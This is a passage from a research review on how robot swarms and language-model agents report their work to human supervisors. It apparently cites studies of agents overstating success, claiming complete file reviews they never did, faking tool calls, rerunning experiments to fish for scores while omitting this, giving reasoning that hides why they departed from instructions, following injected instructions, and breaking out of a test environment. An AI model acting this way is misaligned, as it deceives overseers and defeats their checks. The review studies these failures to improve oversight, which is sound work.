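A summary is readable because it leaves out most of the individual robots, including those that have failed. Suppose 190 drones are searching a bay while ten with faulty compasses have drifted two kilometres out to sea. The swarm's centre moves by only 100 metres, which an operator could easily attribute to the wind. An ellipse drawn around the whole swarm would stretch out to sea, but it could look much the same for one stray drone as for ten. If the swarm split evenly between two coves, its centre would lie halfway between them, where there might be no drones. A density map would show the split but could still miss a single stray drone.

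In the experiment by Roundtree and colleagues, a few drones were sometimes lost by accident when a swarm moved its base and they failed to follow. They never received later orders, so they may have gone on exploring a target after the operator had told the swarm to abandon it. The window for that target then showed some remaining support, and the researchers think this may have led some people to repeat an order they needed to give only once.

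The researchers suggest showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the order, and hiding lost drones after a while. This would match what operators expect and might stop them from repeating the order. But the display would show an order as having taken effect before it had, and would hide drones that were no longer under control. A message such as "Order sent, 6 drones have not received it" would explain the remaining support without hiding the problem.

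Measures of success can miss the same thing. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people helped 20 simulated robots find the source of a signal. Each robot steered by the strongest signal it or its neighbours had found. The robots couldn't detect certain hazards, which disabled any robot that entered them. The operators received warnings about them and could mark them on a map or push nearby robots away with a swipe. In some trials the hazards appeared in scattered places, and in others they moved or spread.

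The researchers froze the task to ask questions, as in SAGAT, and also used SART ratings. People who answered more questions correctly tended to bring the robots closer to the target, and perception and projection mattered most. Performance improved with practice while awareness stayed about the same, so people also got better at using the controls. Everyone used the same interface, so the experiment can't show whether a different display would have raised awareness.

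Its main measure of performance was the average position of the robots that were still active. An operator who lost half the swarm could therefore score well if the survivors were near the target. Wattearachchi and colleagues do list lost and trapped robots among the things an operator needs to know about, and they examine deactivations in a companion paper. But a display that showed only the centre of the active robots would hide losses from the operator in the same way.

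A display can summarise the healthy drones and mark those with problems individually, but this works only if the marks are rare. If software checks 200 drones once a minute and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, the operator will get about two false alarms every minute and will soon ignore them. Grouping drones with the same fault into one alert would help, as would delaying alerts until a problem has lasted long enough to matter. Complete records of each drone would let investigators find out later what the summary had missed.

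A drone can also differ from the rest of the swarm without being faulty. In the earlier table, the 20 drones that favour the cove are in the minority, but they have found the better site. A display that showed only the swarm's leading choice would hide the evidence the operator needs to overrule it. Missing, faulty and dissenting drones therefore need different marks, because the operator might send someone to look for a missing drone, recall a faulty one and support a dissenting one.

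Experiments could test this by disabling a few drones partway through a mission and giving a few others better information than the rest. If people with the collective icons still chose better targets but took much longer to notice the disabled drones, designers would know that the summary makes individual failures harder to notice.

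## Reports from language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan, call software tools and act over many steps, often for hours while its supervisor does something else. Unlike a drone in a swarm, which cannot explain where the swarm is going, it can write a paragraph about every step it takes. Many such agents already show a trace, a running list of their actions with commentary. The trace may contain most of the information the SAT model requires, but spread over hundreds of lines, so designers mainly have to select and arrange it. The commentary may be false, but the example below assumes it is true.

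### A database migration at three levels

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online shop's records to a new server over a weekend without closing the shop. After several hours, the agent stops for approval before switching the shop to the new server. The table gives an invented example of what the agent could report.

| Level | What the agent reports | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal as it has understood it, its current step, and what it has read or changed | The goal is to move every record the shop still needs. The agent has copied all 40 tables and changed one settings file. Next, it will switch the shop over. |
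| 2 | Its evidence, constraints, assumptions and rejected options | Record counts match in 39 tables. The agent left out 1,200 orders with no customer number, assuming they were tests. It rejected a faster method that would have closed the shop for three hours. |
| 3 | Expected effects, likely failures, and whether anyone can undo them | The switch will take two minutes. Customers may briefly see old stock levels. The company can switch back without loss until the first new order arrives. |
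| 3, uncertainty | What it doesn't know | It could not test card payments, so they may fail after the switch. |

The work looks finished if the agent reports only Level 1 information. If it also reports Level 2, a manager who knows that telephone orders have no customer number can see that the agent has dropped real orders. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring programs can find cases like this, where an agent makes an assumption or departs from its instructions without telling the user.

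At Level 3, reversibility matters more for language-model agents than it usually does for drones. An operator can often redirect a drone that is on the wrong route, but nobody can restore a deleted database without a backup. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, distinguishes moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. It also considers whether the user asked for the action, how serious a mistake would be and whether other people would see the result. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, similarly cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

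Approval prompts often leave out the effects of an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for the migration might show the name of a script but not that running it will switch the whole shop over.

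When one person supervises several agents, they can also miss an error even though every agent's report is accurate. Suppose one agent copies the tables and another checks the copies. If the second agent gets its list of expected records from the first, which has already removed the 1,200 orders, it will report that every record is present even though the orders are missing. A display for a group of agents therefore needs to show where each agent got its information (Level 2) and what their combined actions will do (Level 3).

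### How the supervisor's job differs

The levels fit a software agent fairly easily, but the conditions under which people use the reports are different.

| Condition | Typical vehicle experiment | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Two plans, one of them right | Open-ended |
| Display | Map, icons and scales | Mostly text, code and screenshots |
| Right answer | The experimenter knows it | Often unclear or a matter of preference |
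| Goal | A commander sets it for each mission | The user may change it after seeing results |
| Workload | One mission at a time | Often several runs, which the user checks later |
| Training | Practice on the task, or professional experience | Often none |

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw most of these differences when 12 employees of a technology company used a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The aquarium's prices also varied by day. Three people spotted this, and they wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Researchers can't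 count hits and correct rejections in such a task until they settle what each person would accept as correct.

Participants also changed their goals, for example by adding dishes to a food order after seeing the menu. When the agent stopped for approval, several wanted to be able to propose an alternative, not just accept or reject the action. Unlike a participant in a two-plan experiment, someone who rejects the database switch still has to decide what to do about the missing orders.

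People wanted to leave the agent running and return later, but then found its long trace hard to review. Checking can also decline within a session. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants often checked intermediate results early on, but did so less in the second half as they hurried to finish. Their trust in language models in general averaged 3.6 out of 7 before the task, while their trust in the system they then used averaged 5.5.

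Most of these differences make bad work harder to catch, so results from drone experiments may be too optimistic. But the manager can usually pause the migration and count the orders on both servers, whereas a drone operator can rarely stop the mission to test a forecast.

### Four screens for the same request

The closest test of the SAT approach so far concerns requests for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask for approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

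Eighty volunteers recruited through social media each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They were assigned to four screens, 20 people to each. The first screen briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete log of events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left people to judge whether this broke the instructions.

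In SAT terms, the first two screens are mostly Level 1. The log supplies the material for Level 2, and the statement of consequences is a Level 3 projection. The table's last two columns are rough estimates of sensitivity and response bias, calculated from the group totals.

| Screen | Harmless requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 92% | 55% | 16 seconds | 1.26 | −0.75 |
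| Exact action | 90% | 43% | 23 seconds | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Instructions and log | 88% | 33% | 39 seconds | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Linked consequence | 86% | 24% | 33 seconds | 1.77 | −0.19 |

As the screens showed more information, people got better at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones and became less inclined to approve. The Recommender's fuller display, which marked a preferred answer, had made people more inclined to agree. The difference may be because these screens marked no preferred answer and put the user's own restriction next to the evidence. Participants also saw far more bad requests than the Recommender's users did.

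Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of linking it is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the fourth screen. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, however, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen, so a single sentence may not be enough to explain a long chain.

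The fuller screens also take more work. Workload ratings rose from 27 out of 100 with the short description to 43 with the linked consequence. If people reviewed 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and behaved as they did in the experiment, the linked screen would prevent about three more unsafe approvals than the short description would. People would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. The extra refusals and time may be worthwhile before an agent deletes a customer database, but not before it renames a file.

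The statements in this experiment were correct. The monitoring program that would produce such statements in practice detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test, so a real screen would sometimes leave out the consequence that mattered.

### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

A display can also make checking easier without helping people catch more errors. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 new participants to judge answers from the same browser agent. Each person saw four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface, and half the answers were wrong. The new interface listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked each item to its evidence.

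People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers. The Recommender experiments found the same pattern. People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the trace, but those who missed one were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

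All these differences are uncertain because the study had 12 participants. Confidence may have risen because the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong. Green ticks could then reassure people about a bad answer.

An earlier comparison by the same team suggests that describing the agent's process can reassure people too. People caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format was tested on different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, likewise found that plausible plans could lead people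 to misplace their trust. A sensible plan to copy and check every table doesn't show whether the agent copied every order.

Status reports can cause the same mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks in two, and visibly failed the checks in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

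The programmers readily noticed the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with agents made no significant difference.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups were small and their tasks differed, and the experiment varied whether people received a sign of failure, not how well the agent explained its work. Still, the result suggests that "all checks passed" is a poor status report unless it also lists what nobody has checked, such as card payments in the migration.

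User satisfaction is a weak substitute for these measures. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), satisfaction differed by only 3.1% between versions of a software agent with and without a planning step. The planning step changes both the agent's work and what the user sees, so the comparison can't isolate the value of showing a plan.

Detailed reports can have a different effect when the supervisor is a language model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to judge restaurant recommendations, and varied how much detail the models got about how the recommendations had been checked. The models caught at least 99% of errors whatever the description, because the evidence was always visible. But the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no description and 96% with the most detailed one. The judgments of the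 two most advanced models barely changed. A report that works for a human supervisor therefore needs separate testing before a company gives it to an automated one.

### What transparency costs

The experiments measure the reader's time but not the work of building the reports. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, and five worked in roles such as design and product management.

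One interviewee described the "catch-22" of the title: a business needs transparency to trust a system in the long run, but may not ask for it until somebody has shown that the system works. Naik and colleagues conclude that building transparency in from the start can take a lot of resources, which are hard to justify while users still doubt the system's value. Another interviewee observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. The records they need may not exist by then.

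Different readers also need different reports, so one display can't easily serve them all. One developer wanted to know what information an agent had at every moment, because some of it could be faulty. That much detail could overwhelm ordinary users, but a summary that suits them could leave out what an auditor needs. In the migration, the manager needs to know that 1,200 orders are missing, the developer needs to know the rule that excluded them, and the auditor needs a record of who approved the switch.

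The interviews record opinions at one company and do not measure any of these drawbacks. Frequent reports also take up the user's attention. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Language models in drone supervision

A few researchers have used language models in the setting where the SAT model began. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026), seven people monitored a simulated drone looking for casualties. Each did the task both with the standard screens alone and with added guidance from a model that interprets images and text.

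With the guidance, average ratings of mental demand fell from 2.3 to 1.4 on a five-point scale, effort from 2.4 to 1.4 and frustration from 2.9 to 1.9. Trust averaged 4.6 out of 5. But the task itself lasted only about five minutes, and the researchers did not report how accurately people performed it, so the ratings can't show whether people were right to trust the model.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) examined reliance in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Participants investigated possible cyberattacks on drones after the event, using either a dashboard or a chat interface built on a language model. The chat interface improved perceived usability but lowered appropriate self-reliance, which usually means keeping one's own correct judgement when the system is wrong.

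Language models may reduce operators' work least when operators most need help. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed robots through a system that combines a language model with formal rules about the order of events. Their heart rate and skin conductance, both signs of stress, rose when a plan failed and they had to ask the model for another.

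Other drone projects provide less evidence about supervision. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with experience of drones or robots watched recorded missions and generally preferred the new language-model system to the alternatives, but they did not supervise it live. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one instruction into a mission for up to five drones and offers a rule for predicting how long the mission will take. This prediction would be a useful Level 3 forecast, but the researchers have not tested it with operators.

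### Proposals that rest on analogy

Much of the advice on reports from language-model agents is likewise untested. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* applies the three levels to systems ranging from vehicles to virtual assistants, but includes no user experiment. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) suggest borrowing another idea from drone planning by having users limit an agent's resources, tools and scope beforehand instead of approving every action. For the migration, one such limit might be "never delete anything on the old server". This would spare the manager many prompts, but it would not have saved the 1,200 orders, because the agent failed to copy them rather than deleting them.

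Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, argue that agents should be transparent when they start, while they work and when they finish, and should gain independence in stages, as self-driving cars have. The comparison is imperfect because a car's record is a fair guide to its next journey, which is much the same job as the last, whereas an agent that has handled invoices well for a year may be unreliable the first time it moves a database.

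The mapping of the SAT levels onto the migration is also an analogy. Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing it, but their third screen added the user's instructions and the history together, so they can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could test the mapping directly by showing groups of supervisors the same agent's work with Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, Levels 1 and 3, or all three. Some migrations would have a hidden fault, such as the missing orders, and supervisors would have to reject the switch and repair the fault. The group with Levels 1 and 3 would be especially informative because experimenters have rarely tried that combination, even with drones.

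## Whether a language-model agent's account matches what it does

In the vehicle experiments, a mistake in the agent's plan was usually visible on its display. The Recommender's bar charts showed the figures behind its advice, so when it underestimated the delay from a storm, the operator could find the wrong figure in the charts. In other experiments, researchers wrote the reasons and made them match the plan. Operators therefore never had to question whether the displayed reasons were the real ones.

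A language-model agent's explanation of what it does can be plausible and wrong. A belief-desire-intention program stores its beliefs and goals as separate entries, which a display can copy. A language model has no such list, so it generates an explanation as it generates any other text. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may make people more likely to accept a recommendation without identifying its actual basis.

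The agent that left 1,200 orders out of the shop's new database reported that it had assumed they were tests. Suppose its copying script had actually skipped every row with an empty field, and the agent supplied the assumption afterwards. The manager would correct the assumption but not the script, and the next migration would again lose rows with empty fields.

### Reports of finished work

Even the simplest reports, about what an agent has done, are often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents against the earlier record of each conversation. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, and 13% contained three or more.

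The team also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, though it had sometimes done real work too. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy when the healthy status was for the previous version. The sample includes only mistakes that users noticed, so subtler kinds may be more common than it suggests.

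Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in a controlled test, reported in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and checked the transcripts to see which files each agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. They had also planted defects for the agents to find.

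| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

More than half of the claims of a complete review would be false even if every agent that read all the files made one. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, partly because admissions were common in the task with the hardest defects, but their users knew to look further.

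The researchers used large collections of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the problem, so the rates are probably lower on easier work. The newest models in the test, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, have since been succeeded. But better models may not solve the problem by themselves, because within the Claude and GPT families, when models skipped files, the more capable ones were about as likely to give a misleading report as the less capable ones.

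A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way to train language models. Both struggled, and reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described the models' methods in detail but left out that the methods had little effect or already existed.

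Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found that the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 admissions, their true error rate could be as high as about 13%, but a supervisor can reasonably give an admission more weight than a claim that everything works.

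### Testing the stated reasons

Researchers test a model's stated reason by checking whether the model behaves as the reason implies, because they can't check a reason against a transcript of actions as they can a claim about what the model did. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a version of this test in which researchers change the factor the model called decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reason predicts. If the migration agent really left out orders because they had no customer number, adding a number should make it copy them, and changing only their dates should make no difference.

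In most such experiments, researchers add a hint to a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") mentions the hint. This gives a clear standard for judging the reasoning but covers only one known influence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints, and finds cases where the reasoning leaves out important parts of the decision. It also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found models answering "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, so at least one of the two explanations must be wrong.

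Models differ widely in how often their reasoning hides the cause of their behaviour. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to follow documents that conflicted with their training. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful to the document in 81% of cases. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the document without saying so, while its reasoning discussed how the document was organised. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation and then departed from it.

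Claude's reasoning gave a responsible-looking reason for what it did, but a supervisor who saw only that reasoning would not know that the model had set its instructions aside. Hossain and colleagues' approval screens suggest that showing the user's original instructions next to the agent's account would partly solve this problem.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning in pairs of responses to the same question. When a model reversed its answer, its reasoning was still 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer, and only the final attribution changed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. When the reasoning is this similar, a supervisor could read nearly all of it without being able to tell which way the model would decide. The similarity doesn't prove that the reasoning is false, because a fair summary of a close question can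 lead to either conclusion.

A more direct test removes one step of the reasoning at a time. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on simple tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74–88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be true, just as a person can judge a film review at a glance and then give accurate reasons they did not need.

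These results vary too much to give a general rate at which models state their real reasons. A company that wants to rely on the reasons an agent gives would have to test the agent's model on the kind of decision the company needs it to make, and repeat the test when the model changes.

### Forecasting their own success

Level 3 reports are easier to score because the forecast can be checked against the outcome. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time.

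The Brier score measures how bad such forecasts are by averaging the squared difference between forecast and result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. An agent that forecast 77% every time and succeeded 22% of the time would score 0.47. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, and always forecasting 22% would score 0.17. A manager would therefore do better to use such an agent's past success rate than its forecasts.

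Agents also seem to learn little from reviewing their own work. In the same experiments, estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. The best calibrated estimates came from prompting the agent to look for bugs, which suggests that a display should ask the agent to look for faults before asking for its forecast.

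A badly calibrated forecast could still help if it were lower when the agent was about to fail. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small models on simulated household tasks. Across different tasks, their confidence scored 0.88 and 0.74, so it reflected which tasks were hard. Across repeated attempts at the same task, both scored about 0.65. Counting the steps the agent had taken scored 0.75 and 0.68, because long attempts usually failed.

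*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally, given their confidence. Their poor choices seem to come mainly from misjudging how likely they are to succeed. A better forecast of an agent's success from another source might therefore improve the agent's decisions as well as its supervisor's.

All these studies concern success or failure on a defined task, so they provide no direct evidence about side effects, such as card payments failing after the shop switches databases. Side effects are harder to forecast and to score because an agent first has to think of them.

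### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's written account is unreliable, developers can try to read what happens inside the model. Anthropic's December statement *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says this has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning and because, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

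In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for describing a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, in words (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method starts with two copies of the model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about what the model computed.

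In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. Researchers confirmed the findings with other methods. A written explanation can omit this kind of fact. But the training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. A description could include a wrong detail and still let the second copy rebuild the numbers, so the descriptions need checking too.

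Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team now focuses partly on catching misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words, and that tools for inspecting activations still need to be improved, evaluated and deployed. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of a small open model's behaviour and found no improvement from interpretability tools. That model is far smaller than the ones Anthropic studies, so the result may not apply to them.

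### Records, checks and separate forecasts

The simplest way to make a Level 1 report match what the agent did is to take the report from software outside the model. A log of every file the agent opened would have exposed the false claims of a complete review. One developer whom Naik and colleagues interviewed wanted audit logs that would let developers and users follow the communication between agents step by step.

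Logs only help if the agent can't alter them, so the recording software has to run somewhere the agent can't write to. In July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

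Someone also has to check the report against the logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to do this claim by claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. With only a one-sentence request, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team produced the detector's instructions and the labels used to score it, so it might do less well by another team's standards. It also checks only what a report claims, so it could pass a write-up like Sol's that never mentions the reruns.

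A log shows that a command ran, but the supervisor has to check the environment to know whether it had the intended effect, for example by counting the orders on both servers. That count would reveal the missing 1,200 orders whatever the agent believed or reported. However, such checks cover only what somebody thought to check. The agent that passed 225 tests still delivered its work to the wrong place, and matching order counts would not show whether card payments work.

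For Level 3, a separate program can calculate the forecast, perhaps from the agent's past results on similar tasks. This fits Mirsky and colleagues' suggestion that confidence statements should be based on demonstrated performance. For the migration, the company could also rehearse the switch on a copy of the shop and time it. But past results are a poor guide to a new kind of task, and a rehearsal misses anything that happens only with real customers.

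None of these remedies restores Level 2, because the log doesn't record why the agent acted. Rerunning the task with one factor changed comes closest, but it requires a copy of the environment and several runs for every reason tested, so it is practical only for important decisions. Mirsky and colleagues propose storing interpretations suggested by language models, along with their evidence, in a structured record. This would make inconsistencies easier to find, but the record would be only as accurate as what the model put into it.

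A display could at least label each item as coming from a log, a check or the agent's own account. In the migration, "copied 40 tables" would be labelled as coming from a log, "record counts match" from a check, and "assumed these orders were tests" from the agent's account. Designers would have to test whether supervisors act on these labels, since labels showing the Recommender's confidence changed how readily people agreed but did not improve their judgement.

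### Why imperfect reasoning is still worth reading

*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight reasoning models, warns that monitoring written reasoning gives a false sense of security if models leave out what influenced them. This is a good reason not to treat an explanation that shows no problems as proof that there are none, but a weaker reason not to read explanations at all, because a supervisor can still use reasoning that reveals only some problems.

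In Epoch AI's test, the write-ups hid reruns that Fable 5 described in the transcripts as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models' reasoning also showed that they had based their methods on existing work, which the write-ups barely acknowledged. Reviewers who read only the write-ups would have known much less about how the work was done.

The security incident at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's report, in which OpenAI estimates that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The company made this estimate in hindsight, and some of the agents were trying to disguise their transcripts. Still, a day's warning would have been valuable even from a system that misses many other cases.

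Monitoring an agent's reasoning can be useful even when the reasoning reveals only some of the problems. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs contain a serious problem, and its reasoning reveals the problem in 40% of those runs. A monitor flags all the runs where the problem is revealed, but also 1% of the good runs. An alarm then raises the chance of a problem from 5% to 68%, which is high enough to justify stopping the agent. The absence of an alarm lowers the chance only to about 3%, so it would be a poor reason to skip the other checks.

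A model's written reasoning is also probably more informative when the task is hard. A model can judge a film review without writing anything down, but a long calculation may depend on the written steps, as o4-mini's answers mostly did. Supervisors most need to understand an agent during this kind of work. Written reasoning becomes less informative as models learn to do more of the work internally, so developers would need to measure how much supervisors can still learn from it with each new release.
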